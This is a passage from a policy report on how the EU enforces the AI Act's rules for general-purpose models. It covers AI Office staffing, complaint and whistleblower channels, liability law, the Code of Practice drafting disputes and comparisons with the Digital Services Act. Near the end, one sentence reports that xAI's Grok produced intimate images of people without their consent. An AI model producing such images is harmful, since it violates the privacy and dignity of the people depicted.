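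Some critics want the Commission to go further. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) recorded criticism of the pace of enforcement. Uuk's later newsletter reports that in November The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain published an open letter to EU leaders, supported by two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell. They want the Commission to follow up its requests with its other powers, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never do this, but it has been slow for an industry that releases new models every few months. The first incidents came to light in July, and in late November the Commission was still asking how many there had been.

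### Does the AI Office have enough people?

Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports a slightly earlier count than Stan's figure of 36 staff in the evaluation unit. In a written answer to a member of the European Parliament, Virkkunen said the AI Office had more than 140 people, with over 40 in its AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Her figure for the safety unit and Stan's figure may cover different groups or use different ways of counting, but both are under half of the 100 that the Code's chairs wanted in the safety unit. Pour Demain, one of the groups behind the open letter, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models, according to Christoph. That is more than four times the 36, though it may cover a wider range of work.

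Whether 36 people are enough depends mostly on how many providers they must monitor. If the class contains 5 to 15 providers, as the chairs assumed, each could have between two and seven people following it. That is a small team, but it could read Model Reports and send questions. Testing takes far more work. Suppose the AI Office assigned four people to each of the four risks that signatories must assess and gave them 20 business days, the minimum that the Code treats as appropriate for most outside tests. Evaluating one model would then occupy 16 people, nearly half the unit, for a month. The AI Office could do that for one or two models at a time, but probably not for every new release.

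The AI Omnibus also added to the office's work by making it responsible for supervising AI systems whose provider developed the underlying model, and those built into very large online platforms and search engines. These products are numerous and popular, and their users will complain about them.

Outside experts can fill part of the gap. The European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist who works on verifying and controlling AI systems, as the AI Office's lead scientific adviser. It can also commission evaluations from members of the scientific panel or other specialists. But the July regulation requires it to consider whether an expert has had a contract with any provider during at least the previous 12 months. Such ties do not automatically exclude anyone. METR and the other organisations that already work inside OpenAI or Anthropic have them, along with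 some of the most relevant experience. The Commission would lose much of the small pool of people who know how to test these models if it applied the rule strictly, but if it is too lenient, it may end up checking a company's claims using evaluators who depend on that company for access.

The open letter calls for fines and for the capacity to verify what providers say, such as how much computing power they used and how their models scored. The second request is at least as urgent as the first, because the AI Office can punish a false answer only if it can tell that it is false.

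## Can citizens, businesses and employees set enforcement in motion?

The AI Office cannot test every model, so it relies on others to tell it when a provider may be breaking the rules. The Commission has opened three channels for such reports. Members of the public can use only one of them, and it does not accept complaints about how a provider tests its models or limits their systemic risks.

| Channel | Who may use it | Does it cover the duties of model providers? | Can the sender stay anonymous? | What the sender hears |
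|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public complaint tool | Anyone | No | No | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is outside the AI Office's remit |
| Complaints from businesses | Companies that build AI systems on a model | Yes | No | A reference number, and a notice if the complaint is ineligible or outside the remit |
| Whistleblower tool | People with a professional connection to a provider | Yes | Yes | Progress updates and follow-up questions in a secure inbox |

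None of the three promises the sender a decision.

### The public complaint tool

Article 85 of the Act lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect an infringement complain to the relevant market surveillance authority, the body that polices AI products. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Decoded*, complainants do not seem to need a personal interest in the case or proof of damage. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a guide from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, says consumers and public interest organisations can also use the complaints tool. The authority must take complaints into account, but Article 85 does not require it to investigate each one.

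According to the text from the European Parliament and Council, the 2026 amendments added Article 75a, which lets the AI Office act on Article 85 complaints about the AI systems it now supervises, such as a model provider's own chatbot. They did not change the wording of Article 85. The tool therefore has a sound legal basis only for AI systems.

On its *AI Act complaints tool* page, the European Commission tells people not to use the form for infringements of Articles 53 to 55, which contain the main duties of model providers. A user could use the form to complain that a company's chatbot hides the fact that it is a machine, but not that the company skipped its test for biological weapons risks before releasing the underlying model.

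This exclusion is a defensible reading of the law. Complaints under Article 85 can concern any infringement of the Act, but they go to market surveillance authorities, which have no power over models under Article 88. Still, the Act does not stop the Commission from accepting information about models from anyone. The Commission could have added a box to the form for such reports without promising to act on them.

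People who complain about an AI system must give their name, the country concerned and a detailed description of the problem. If they agree, the AI Office may pass the complaint to a national authority. Complainants have more rights under EU data protection law. The authority must tell them about the progress and outcome of their case, and they can go to court if they hear nothing for three months.

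National authorities also get better treatment than citizens. If one of them asks the AI Office to look into an AI system the office supervises, the office has four months to say whether it will act and, if not, why. A citizen could complain to a national authority and hope it makes such a request, but the request has to go through a national contact point. Only eight member states had notified the Commission of theirs by March 2026, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai, which cited a European Parliament briefing. Article 88(2) sets no deadline for the Commission to answer when a national authority asks it to use its powers over a model.

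### Complaints from businesses that build on a model

Companies that build AI systems on someone else's model, called "downstream providers", have a stronger right. Article 89(2), which the 2026 amendments also left unchanged, lets them complain to the Commission about the model's provider. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) accepts complaints about any of the duties in Articles 53 to 55, including risk assessment and incident reports. The firm behind the medical chatbot could use this channel if the model's provider refused to hand over documentation the firm needs.

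The firm would have to explain why it qualifies, describe the facts, name the provisions at issue and say why it thinks the provider has infringed them. The Commission says it will examine the information, but does not say it will tell the firm what it concluded.

Firms may also be reluctant to use the channel. According to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* (2026), the Commission keeps personal data from complaints for ten years after it closes the file, and the accused provider can see the file to defend itself. A small firm would be putting its name to an accusation against a supplier it may be unable to replace. It is most likely to take that risk if a problem hurts its business, such as missing documentation. It has less reason to complain about weak testing for biological weapons risks, even though Article 89 makes it one of the few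 outsiders with a formal right to do so.

### The whistleblower tool

Employees often know about a problem before anyone else. The Commission opened a whistleblowing channel for them on 24 November 2025 (Agence Europe, *European Commission encourages whistleblowers to report potential abuses of AI systems*, 2025). Contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies can also use it (Pingen, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, 2026). Whistleblowers can stay anonymous while they answer questions and track their report (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*).

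The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had asked for such a channel in a July 2025 statement, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces. They wanted it to give whistleblowers the same rights as the national channels, including deadlines for replies and clear rules on disclosing trade secrets. National authorities normally have to acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months, or six in justified cases. The Commission's page for its own tool lists no deadline.

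The legal protection comes from Directive (EU) 2019/1937, the EU's whistleblower law, which Article 87 of the AI Act extends to infringements of the Act. This protection began on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower tool* points out that people who used the tool in its first eight months were exposed to retaliation. Some may have had protection anyway, because the directive already covered breaches of other EU laws, such as those on product safety and privacy.

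The directive protects whistleblowers only if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the information is true and that it concerns a breach of EU law. They can report it inside the company or directly to the authorities, including EU bodies. If they go to the press, the directive protects them only in narrower circumstances, for example if the authorities failed to act in time or there is an imminent danger to the public.

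The employer may not then dismiss, demote or otherwise punish the whistleblower. In court, the whistleblower has to show that they made a report and suffered harm, and the employer must prove that it acted for other, justified reasons. This helps the whistleblower, because an employee can rarely prove what a manager was thinking. An employer also cannot rely on a confidentiality agreement if the employee reasonably believed that disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach.

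### Who falls outside the protection

The directive protects people who report breaches of the law, but not everyone who raises a safety concern. In the imagined biological weapons test, a researcher might think the company's ten-point limit is reckless, but if the company set the limit lawfully and kept to it, there may be no breach to report. The researcher could argue that the directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of a law, but relying on that argument would be risky.

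The directive leaves a bigger gap for staff employed outside the EU. The AI Act applies to an American company that sells its model in Europe, but the directive works through the employment laws and courts of the member states. An engineer in San Francisco with a Californian contract can send a report to the AI Office, since the Commission does not limit the tool to people in Europe. If the company then dismissed the engineer, a European court would probably have no jurisdiction. Most of the leading providers are American, so many of the people with the most useful knowledge are in this position.

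The Code goes a little further. Measure 8.3's examples of good practice include telling staff every year about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against workers who inform the authorities, and the second example is not limited to workers in the EU. But a dismissed engineer could not sue on the basis of these examples, and could at most expect the AI Office to ask the company what had happened.

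### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports both sides. OpenAI described the matter as a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out, but gave no further details.

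The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety. Korbak said he was told he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored. In their letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, the researchers said Balesni had removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. They also warned that how OpenAI communicated about the dismissals had discouraged other staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

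The public evidence does not show who is right. OpenAI has not published the messages or the rules that it says the researchers broke. A company can have a good reason to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, even if that person works on safety, but it can also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext.

How far EU law could have protected them depends first on where they worked, which Chan does not mention. If they worked in California, they would have had to rely on state law. The Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects certain safety staff who take concerns to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or responsible people inside the company, but it does not list private evaluators as recipients.

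If they had instead worked in Dublin under Irish contracts, they would still have faced a difficulty, because METR is not a public authority and, as far as anyone has said, OpenAI had not set it up as a channel for whistleblowers. A court might well have treated a conversation with METR as ordinary work rather than a protected report. The letter would not have helped much either, because it was written after the dismissals it describes.

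The dismissed employees would have been in a much better position if they had first reported a suspected breach of Article 55 to the AI Office. OpenAI would then have had to prove its reasons for dismissing them in court, and could not simply have pointed to its policy on sensitive information. Reporting to the AI Office would also have helped them under Measure 8.3, which concerns information for the authorities.

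The Code bans retaliation against some evaluators who test a model after its release, but it has no similar rule for employees who answer evaluators' questions. This gap is odd because the system relies heavily on outside evaluators. If staff fear that a frank answer could get them fired, evaluators working inside the company will learn less. The AI Office could reduce the problem by stating, in guidance on embedded evaluations, that good-faith answers to an appointed evaluator deserve the same protection as a report to the authorities. Giving employees a right they could enforce in court would require legislation.

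### What an injured person can claim

The AI Act does not give victims a right to claim damages from a provider, and any fines go to public funds. Victims can sue under national law. Some countries allow claims for breach of a law that protects individuals, but no court has decided whether Article 55 is such a law.

The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, is more promising. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to bring it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if the manufacturer was not careless, and the maker of a defective component can be liable too.

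If a hospital's AI assistant recommended a dose that killed a patient, the family could sue the firm that built the assistant. They could also sue the provider of the underlying model, as the maker of a component, if the fault lay in the model. They would have to prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which would be very hard without the provider's records.

The directive therefore lets the court order the provider to disclose relevant evidence if the family presents enough facts to make the claim plausible. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets, for example by limiting who may read a document. The court presumes that the product was defective if the provider refuses to comply with the order, or if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The provider can try to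 rebut either presumption.

This way, an injured person could see test results that a journalist would struggle to get from the Commission. If the Commission decided that the provider had broken Article 55 and chose to publish that decision, it might also help prove a defect.

The directive has several limits:

- Only individuals can claim, so Hugging Face could not have used it after the break-in.
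- It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover discrimination or purely financial loss.
- In most countries, a provider can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence may suit AI companies well, because models often show new abilities after release.
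- Products already on the market stay under the 1985 directive, which has no such rule on evidence and does not clearly cover software. A substantial update may bring an older product under the new rules.

In 2022 the Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover more kinds of harm, including discrimination, through claims based on fault. It would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal matters less for systemic-risk models, since the disclosure rule covered high-risk systems and not models as such. But people whose harm falls outside the Product Liability Directive now depend on 27 different national laws.

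### Collective actions

Few people would sue a large AI company on their own over a small loss. Directive (EU) 2020/1828 lets consumer groups and other bodies approved by a member state, called "qualified entities", bring an action on behalf of many consumers. The directive applies to a list of EU laws, to which Article 110 of the AI Act adds the Act itself. The July 2026 amendments made Article 110 apply from 27 July, the day they took effect.

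A qualified entity can ask a court to stop an infringement without proving that anyone suffered a loss. It can also seek compensation, but only if consumers already have a right to it under another law. The directive therefore makes existing product liability claims easier to bring but does not create claims where product liability law provides none.

Nobody yet knows whether a group could use this procedure against a provider that breaks Article 55. The provider would argue that Article 88 gives the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the rules for models. The group could answer that Article 110 adds the whole Act to the list, with no exception for those rules, and that Article 88 divides work between public authorities and does not mention the courts. The group's reading fits the text of Article 110 better, but a national court would probably refer the question to the Court of Justice,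 and a ruling could take well over a year. The group would also have to show harm to consumers' collective interests, but many of the people a biological attack would endanger are not the provider's customers.

### A citizens' group challenges a safety summary

Suppose the company in the imagined test writes in its published summary that the model gave "a small advantage, within our limits". A university team then repeats the test on the version on sale, with 2,000 attempts per group, and finds a gain of 14 points. A citizens' group concludes that the summary is misleading.

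A complainant might start with the public complaint tool, but if the complaint concerns a model provider's duties, the AI Office would reply that it is outside the tool's remit.

The group could send the university's results to the AI Office in an ordinary letter. The EU treaties entitle citizens who write to an institution to an answer, but an acknowledgement would satisfy this right. The group could also contact members of the scientific panel, who may decide to send the Commission a qualified alert. Neither step obliges the Commission to investigate.

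Next, it could look for a business that builds on the model and is willing to complain under Article 89. Since the Act does not expressly require a safety summary, the business should argue that the company failed to assess the risk properly under Article 55, and use the 14-point result as evidence. The Commission would examine the complaint, but the business might never learn the outcome.

The group might even try to qualify as a downstream provider itself. The Act's definition of a provider includes organisations that offer an AI system free of charge under their own name, so the group could put on the market a simple chatbot built on the model. The Commission might reject this as artificial, but the wording gives the group a reasonable argument.

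Someone inside the company who knows that managers ignored a warning about the small sample can use the whistleblower tool. The group cannot use the tool on that person's behalf because it has no professional connection to the company. The group could also ask the Commission for the Model Report, but the request would take months and probably be partly refused.

The remaining option is consumer law. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans misleading claims to consumers about a product, including its risks and test results, if the claims are likely to affect a consumer's decision. A court can require the company to produce evidence for a factual claim and treat the claim as false if the company does not. The directive is also on the list of laws that can be enforced through collective actions, so the group could ask a qualified entity to sue for an order to stop the claim.

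The company would reply that it wrote the summary for safety experts and that no consumer chose the chatbot because of it. This defence is quite strong if the summary appears on a technical page, and much weaker if the company repeats the claim in its advertising. The group could not obtain damages, because the model has not yet harmed anyone.

Of these options, only a consumer case would entitle the group's side to a reasoned ruling on the claim. The court would decide whether the company had misled its customers, but only the Commission can decide whether a 14-point gain made the model too dangerous to stay on the market.

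## Who holds the Commission and its AI Office to account?

Most safety information goes only to the AI Office, so the public depends on the Office to check it carefully and on the bodies that can question the Office. If an official overlooked the small sample in the imagined biological weapons test, nobody outside the company and the Office would know to ask about it.

### What each overseer can demand

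The EU treaties and the AI Act give six bodies some part in overseeing the Commission's work on AI.

| Body | What it can demand or decide | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| European Parliament | Answers to members' questions, and information about spending | Cannot order the AI Office to investigate a provider |
| AI Board (member states) | Nothing, but it can give opinions on its own initiative | The Commission can disregard them |
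| Advisory forum | Nothing, but it advises when the Commission or the Board asks | The Commission can disregard its advice |
| European Court of Auditors | Any document it needs for an audit | Examines how the EU spends money, not whether a model is safe |
| European Ombudsman | The Commission's reply to a complaint, and access to its files | Can only recommend a remedy |
| Court of Justice of the EU | Can annul decisions, rule that the Commission unlawfully failed to act, and change fines | Needs someone with the right to sue |

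Members of the Parliament can put written questions to the Commission, which should normally answer within six weeks. Virkkunen's figures for the AI Office's staff came from such an answer. A quarter of the members can request a committee of inquiry into alleged breaches of EU law, though the committee cannot punish an official who withholds a document. An agreement between the Parliament and the Commission lets some members read confidential papers under strict conditions. A member who read an alarming Model Report this way could press the Commission about it in private but could not quote it in public.

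The AI Board has more influence than its advisory role suggests, because the Commission needs the member states' cooperation. In 2025, the Board helped assess whether the Code of Practice was adequate. But Uuk's summary of its meeting on 18 November 2026 mentions industrial AI, prohibited practices and a review of technological developments, but doesn't mention the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Board also agreed to elect its chair for two years. An elected chair would have more time to learn the subject than one who changed with the EU Council's presidency, which rotates every six months.

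The advisory forum brings together businesses, civil society and academics. It first met in June 2026, ten months after the providers' duties began. According to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*, the AI Office briefed members on enforcement in November, then offered them two possible topics for advice, AI companions and AI agents. If the forum takes its topics from the office it might criticise, it is more a source of expertise than a check. But it must publish an annual report on its activities, which its members could use to raise other subjects.

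The Court of Justice has much stronger powers, but providers can use them far more easily than the public can. A provider has two months to challenge a decision addressed to it, and Article 101 also lets the Court cancel, reduce or increase a fine. A citizens' group can normally challenge only a decision that concerns it directly and individually, and a decision to leave a company's model on the market rarely does. As a result, hardly anyone except governments and EU institutions can sue over too little enforcement.

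Even those institutions can win a case for failure to act only if the Commission had a duty to act. The Commission can generally choose whether to open an investigation, but Article 52(6) obliges it to ensure that a list of systemic-risk models is published. If the Parliament formally called on the Commission to publish the list on 1 February 2027, the Commission would have until 1 April to respond, and the Parliament would then have about two months to sue. The lack of a deadline in Article 52(6) would be a weak defence, because EU courts expect institutions to act within a reasonable time, and the providers' duties would by then have applied for eighteen months.

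### When the Commission must report on its own work

Article 112 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the Commission to review the law at set dates. Three of these reviews matter most for the supervision of models.

| Deadline | What the Commission must assess |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2028 | How the AI Office works, and whether it needs more powers or resources |
| 2 August 2029, then every four years | The whole Act, including how enforcement is organised and whether the EU needs a separate agency |
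| 2 August 2031 | How enforcement has worked in the first years |

The Commission must send its reports to the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments. It must also take into account the findings of the Parliament, the Council and the Board. But the Commission writes the reports itself, so in 2028 it will evaluate the AI Office, one of its own departments. Article 112 expressly requires the Commission to publish the 2029 report, but contains no such requirement for the report on the AI Office.

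The timing is a bigger weakness, because the first evaluation of the AI Office is due two years after the Commission gained its enforcement powers, and developers may release several generations of models in that time. Article 112 does not require an annual count of the Model Reports the office received, the reports it questioned or the models it tested. Those figures would help the Parliament ask better questions without revealing any company's secrets.

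### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The drafting of the Code shows how this oversight works when people use it. The Commission appointed thirteen experts in September 2024 to write the text. Kroet reported that about 1,000 participants could comment through plenary sessions and workshops. The companies that would have to follow the Code also met the chairs in separate workshops.

The AI Office hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a Brussels think tank, to support the process. The Commission planned to publish the Code in early May 2025 but did so only in July.

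This arrangement had advantages, since independent experts know more about AI than most officials and a thousand participants can spot mistakes that a small team would miss. But it also divided responsibility. The experts were not elected and did not work for the Commission, while the Commission could say it had not written the text. When the third draft caused a dispute in March 2025, critics took their objections to Virkkunen, who had not drafted it but whose department would have to approve the result.

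### The dispute over fundamental rights

The third draft required signatories to assess the same four risks as the final Code. It moved many risks to fundamental rights into an appendix of other risks "for potential consideration". The appendix included discrimination, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent, and signatories could decide whether to assess them.

Seven of the Parliament's negotiators on the AI Act and a representative of the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated for the member states, objected in a letter to Virkkunen. Agence Europe's *Latest version of General Purpose AI Code of Practice* quotes their complaint that assessing and mitigating such risks had become "suddenly entirely voluntary".

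They mainly argued that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly mentions fundamental rights, and that a code of practice cannot narrow a law. They also accused the drafters of confusing which models belong in the systemic-risk class with which risks their providers must assess. They argued that a model may enter the class because of its advanced capabilities, but its provider must then examine every kind of harm the definition lists.

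Sixteen organisations and individuals, including the Ada Lovelace Institute and ARTICLE 19, made a similar case in *Civil society’s urgent warning* (2025). They explained that companies could choose whether to select discrimination as a risk, and that leaving it out could weaken later steps. A company's outside evaluators would not have to test for discrimination, and the company could tell businesses building on its model that it had no information about discrimination to share.

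The letter's signatories then answered three reasons that the drafters had given for the change.

The drafters wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories replied that only one of the frameworks the drafters cited made a serious attempt to address human rights or child sexual abuse content. This reply is convincing because existing practice cannot determine what the law requires of companies, though it may show what they can manage.

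The drafters also thought that companies making finished products should deal with these harms, because the harms arise more clearly in those products. They were partly right, since whether a recruitment tool discriminates depends on how an employer uses it, but the model's provider chooses the training data and fine-tuning. As the signatories pointed out, the Act gives providers their own duties, regardless of what other companies must do.

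The drafters' best argument was that a systemic risk has to arise from high-impact capabilities. The definition does require the risk to be "specific" to those capabilities, which Hacker and colleagues read as excluding risks that are about as great in older models. The negotiators' comparison with the Digital Services Act is weak, because that law, which requires the largest platforms to assess risks to fundamental rights, has no similar condition. A court would also give more weight to the words of the AI Act than to what its negotiators later said they meant.

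Even so, the drafters' argument did not justify making a whole category optional. They excused companies from investigating on the basis of whether a risk had grown with a model's capabilities, but a company can apply that test only after some investigation.

### Where the final text ended up

The published Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, restored part of what the critics wanted. Appendix 1.1 lists fundamental rights among five types of risk, alongside public health, safety, public security and society as a whole. Signatories must draw on the appendix's examples, which include discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But Appendix 1.4, which lists the risks every signatory must treat as systemic, still contains only the original four. It mentions fundamental rights only as something that harmful manipulation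 could undermine.

Under Measure 2.1, a company first lists risks from the five types, then keeps those that meet the Act's definition. Only these and the four specified risks go through the full assessment.

The second step can decide whether a risk stays on the company's list, as two invented cases show. In the first, a new model rates identical job applications four points lower when they carry a woman's name, and its predecessor did the same. The company has to consider discrimination but could conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and drop it. In the second, a new model can identify 60% of anonymous bloggers from their writing style, up from 5% for its predecessor. This threat to privacy and free expression has grown sharply with the model's capabilities, so the company should keep it on the list, although it is not one of the four.

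The critics therefore won a duty to consider these risks, but no guarantee that companies will assess them fully. Each company first decides which risks to assess fully, and the AI Office can question that decision because the Model Report describes how the company identified its risks. The public cannot see whether a company dropped a risk for a good reason. If the AI Office accepts poor reasons, the weaker rule of the third draft could return in practice, even with the text unchanged.

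### Did AI companies have privileged access?

Two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, argued in April 2025 that technology companies had "structural advantages" when the Code was being drafted and had used them to weaken it. They based this on interviews and lobbying papers. In one confidential paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. The US mission to the EU also wrote to the Commission to oppose the Code. The Commission denied that technology companies had more access than others.

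There was good reason to meet providers separately, because they had to explain whether they could carry out the proposed tests. But such meetings also let companies argue for weaker duties when nobody is there to disagree. Several important changes between the second and third drafts favoured providers, including the weaker commitment to publish safety information. These changes fit the campaigners' account but don't prove it, since the chairs could have found the arguments convincing or worried that major companies would refuse to sign.

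The two groups also prepared a complaint to the European Ombudsman about the consultancies. Kroet (2025) reported in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* that Wavestone had agreed to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. The Commission's tender had excluded organisations with conflicting interests that might harm their work. The campaigners said the Commission had not responded to their concerns, according to Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025).

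The campaigners had reasonable grounds to ask why the Commission thought these contracts acceptable, because conflict-of-interest rules exist so that outsiders do not have to prove what happened in private meetings. The evidence does not show that a consultant changed any part of the Code, and a consultancy might even profit from stricter rules, since clients would pay for help in following them. No inquiry into this complaint was easy to find in December 2026.

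### What the Ombudsman has looked into

The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, did open an inquiry into the content of the Code. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the Parliament and one of the negotiators who signed the March letter, complained about energy disclosure. The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models consume, but the Code contains an exemption for missing data (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*).

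The Commission told Lagodinsky that it could not amend the Code, only decide whether it was adequate as a whole. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation* reports that Anjinho asked the Commission to justify that position and to address the energy rules directly. Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act* dates the inquiry to 19 February 2026. Anjinho wanted a first meeting by 20 March, but no outcome was easy to find in December.

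This small dispute has wider consequences because, if the Commission is right, nobody has to defend an individual clause of the Code. The experts have finished their work, and the Commission says it can judge only the whole text. But since the Commission can reject the entire Code, it can also tell the drafters which clause would lead it to do so.

Anjinho also examined how the Commission ensures transparency when European standards bodies write technical standards for AI. The standards may eventually matter more than the Code because they will give providers another way to show compliance. In a letter of 30 April, Anjinho (2026) asked to discuss whether the Commission had legal means to demand more openness from those bodies. She closed the inquiry on 25 November without finding maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply (2026).

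An Ombudsman's finding against the Commission may still change little. The platform X published a report on the risk assessment required by the Digital Services Act, but left parts out. When someone requested the full version, the Commission refused without examining the document individually. According to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*, Ombudsman Anjinho confirmed on 7 May 2026 that this was maladministration, after an inquiry of about twenty months. The Commission did not follow her recommendation to give the widest possible access. A journalist who requests a Model Report could likewise obtain a finding of maladministration and still not receive the report.

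Anjinho is also looking into the Commission's appointment of Jim Hagemann Snabe as its special envoy for industrial AI. Campaigners allege that Snabe's board positions and shares in AI companies create conflicts of interest, according to Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*. His role is to promote AI in industry, not to supervise models. The inquiry is relevant here mainly because the Commission has to do both, and the public needs to know how it keeps the interests of one job from influencing the other.

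### Parliament's scrutiny since August 2026

Members of the Parliament from several parties, including the Commission president's own, have criticised the Commission's enforcement. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat who had signed the March letter, said enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, Uuk reports. Voss thought the Commission worked too slowly for such a fast-moving technology. Benifei had already complained about how the EU learned of the Hugging Face breach, and two other members supported the open letter calling for fuller enforcement.

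The Parliament held a plenary debate on AI governance on 22 October. *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (Soares, 2026) reports broad support for international cooperation, including with the United States and China, but disagreement about how strictly to regulate companies. Jozef Síkela, the commissioner for international partnerships, spoke for the Commission, which also defended its withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive. Some members want to revive the directive. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) and Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal.

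These policy debates are useful, but they reveal little about whether the AI Office is supervising a particular provider well. No committee hearing devoted to that question was easy to find. Members may learn more by asking narrow questions. The question about staff produced a number that anyone could compare with the chairs' recommendation, and Lagodinsky's complaint made the Commission explain what it thought it could do about the Code. If members asked how many Model Reports the AI Office had received, and how many it had challenged, the Commission would find it hard to answer with a general statement about safety.

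### Who will review the Code?

The chairs responsible for the safety chapter expected it to become outdated quickly. In July 2025 they asked the Commission to publish a procedure for updating it, with regular reviews, such as every two years. Providers would then know when to expect changes. The chairs also wanted the AI Office to issue guidance between reviews and to allow emergency updates that could take effect immediately, but only in "very rare and exceptional cases".

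A two-year cycle would make the first review due in July 2027, more than a year before the Commission has to evaluate the AI Office under Article 112. The review could deal with problems the 2026 incidents exposed, such as the lack of a separate duty to report near misses. It would also let the Commission compare the risks companies considered with those they kept, and decide whether Appendix 1.4 needs a fifth entry.

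The chairs suggested that reviews should include outside experts and other interested groups but need not be as thorough as the original nine-month process. A shorter process would suit a fast-changing field. It would also favour the largest providers, which can send specialists to Brussels at short notice more easily than a children's charity or a university laboratory can.

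## What would fuller public accountability require?

Several laws already require some of the openness that the AI Act leaves out. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires the largest online platforms to publish their risk assessments and audits, and three US states have passed laws requiring AI developers to publish safety documents. Experience with these laws is a good guide to what the EU could require of AI providers and which requirements might achieve less than hoped.

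### What online platforms have to publish

The DSA's strictest duties apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. These companies must assess their systemic risks every year. Hacker and colleagues group the risks into illegal content, harm to fundamental rights, threats to elections and civic debate, and harm to minors and public well-being. Under Article 37, the companies must also pay an independent auditor to check their compliance each year.

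Article 42 then requires a company to publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, along with its risk assessment, countermeasures and response to the auditor's recommendations. The company can remove confidential or dangerous details, but it must send regulators the full text and its reasons for the removals. The Code of Practice has no such rule for AI providers' safety summaries.

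Waiting for the audit delays publication. The first platforms assessed their risks in the late summer of 2023, but most people could not read the results until around November 2024. With the same delay, the public would not learn about the risks of an AI model released in September 2027 until December 2028, when the company might already have replaced it. An AI rule should therefore require the company to publish its own assessment at release and the audit later.

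Critics have also found the audits uneven. Auditors interpreted the same duties differently, and some gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This is partly because the law lists systemic risks without defining the term. Hacker and colleagues cite research by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario on a "convergence problem", in which experts from different disciplines can each model a systemic risk properly and still get incompatible results. For example, one auditor might count the harmful posts a platform removed while another counts the people who saw those posts before removal, and the two could reach opposite verdicts even if both did competent work.

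Outsiders need their own evidence. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers apply for a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, a right they have been able to use in practice since October 2025. A national regulator decides which researchers qualify. Under the AI Act's code of practice, by contrast, the provider chooses which outside evaluators get free access to its models.

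The Commission has enforced the DSA's transparency rules, but slowly. In December 2025, two years after opening the case, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The Ombudsman also found maladministration in the Commission's handling of a request for the parts that X had removed from its published risk report.

X also shows how differently EU law treats a platform and a model. Hacker and colleagues mention that Grok, the model made by X's sister company xAI, produced intimate images of people on X without their consent. X must assess such risks and eventually publish the assessment, while xAI can submit its assessment of the model to the AI Office without publishing it.

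### What American states require of AI developers

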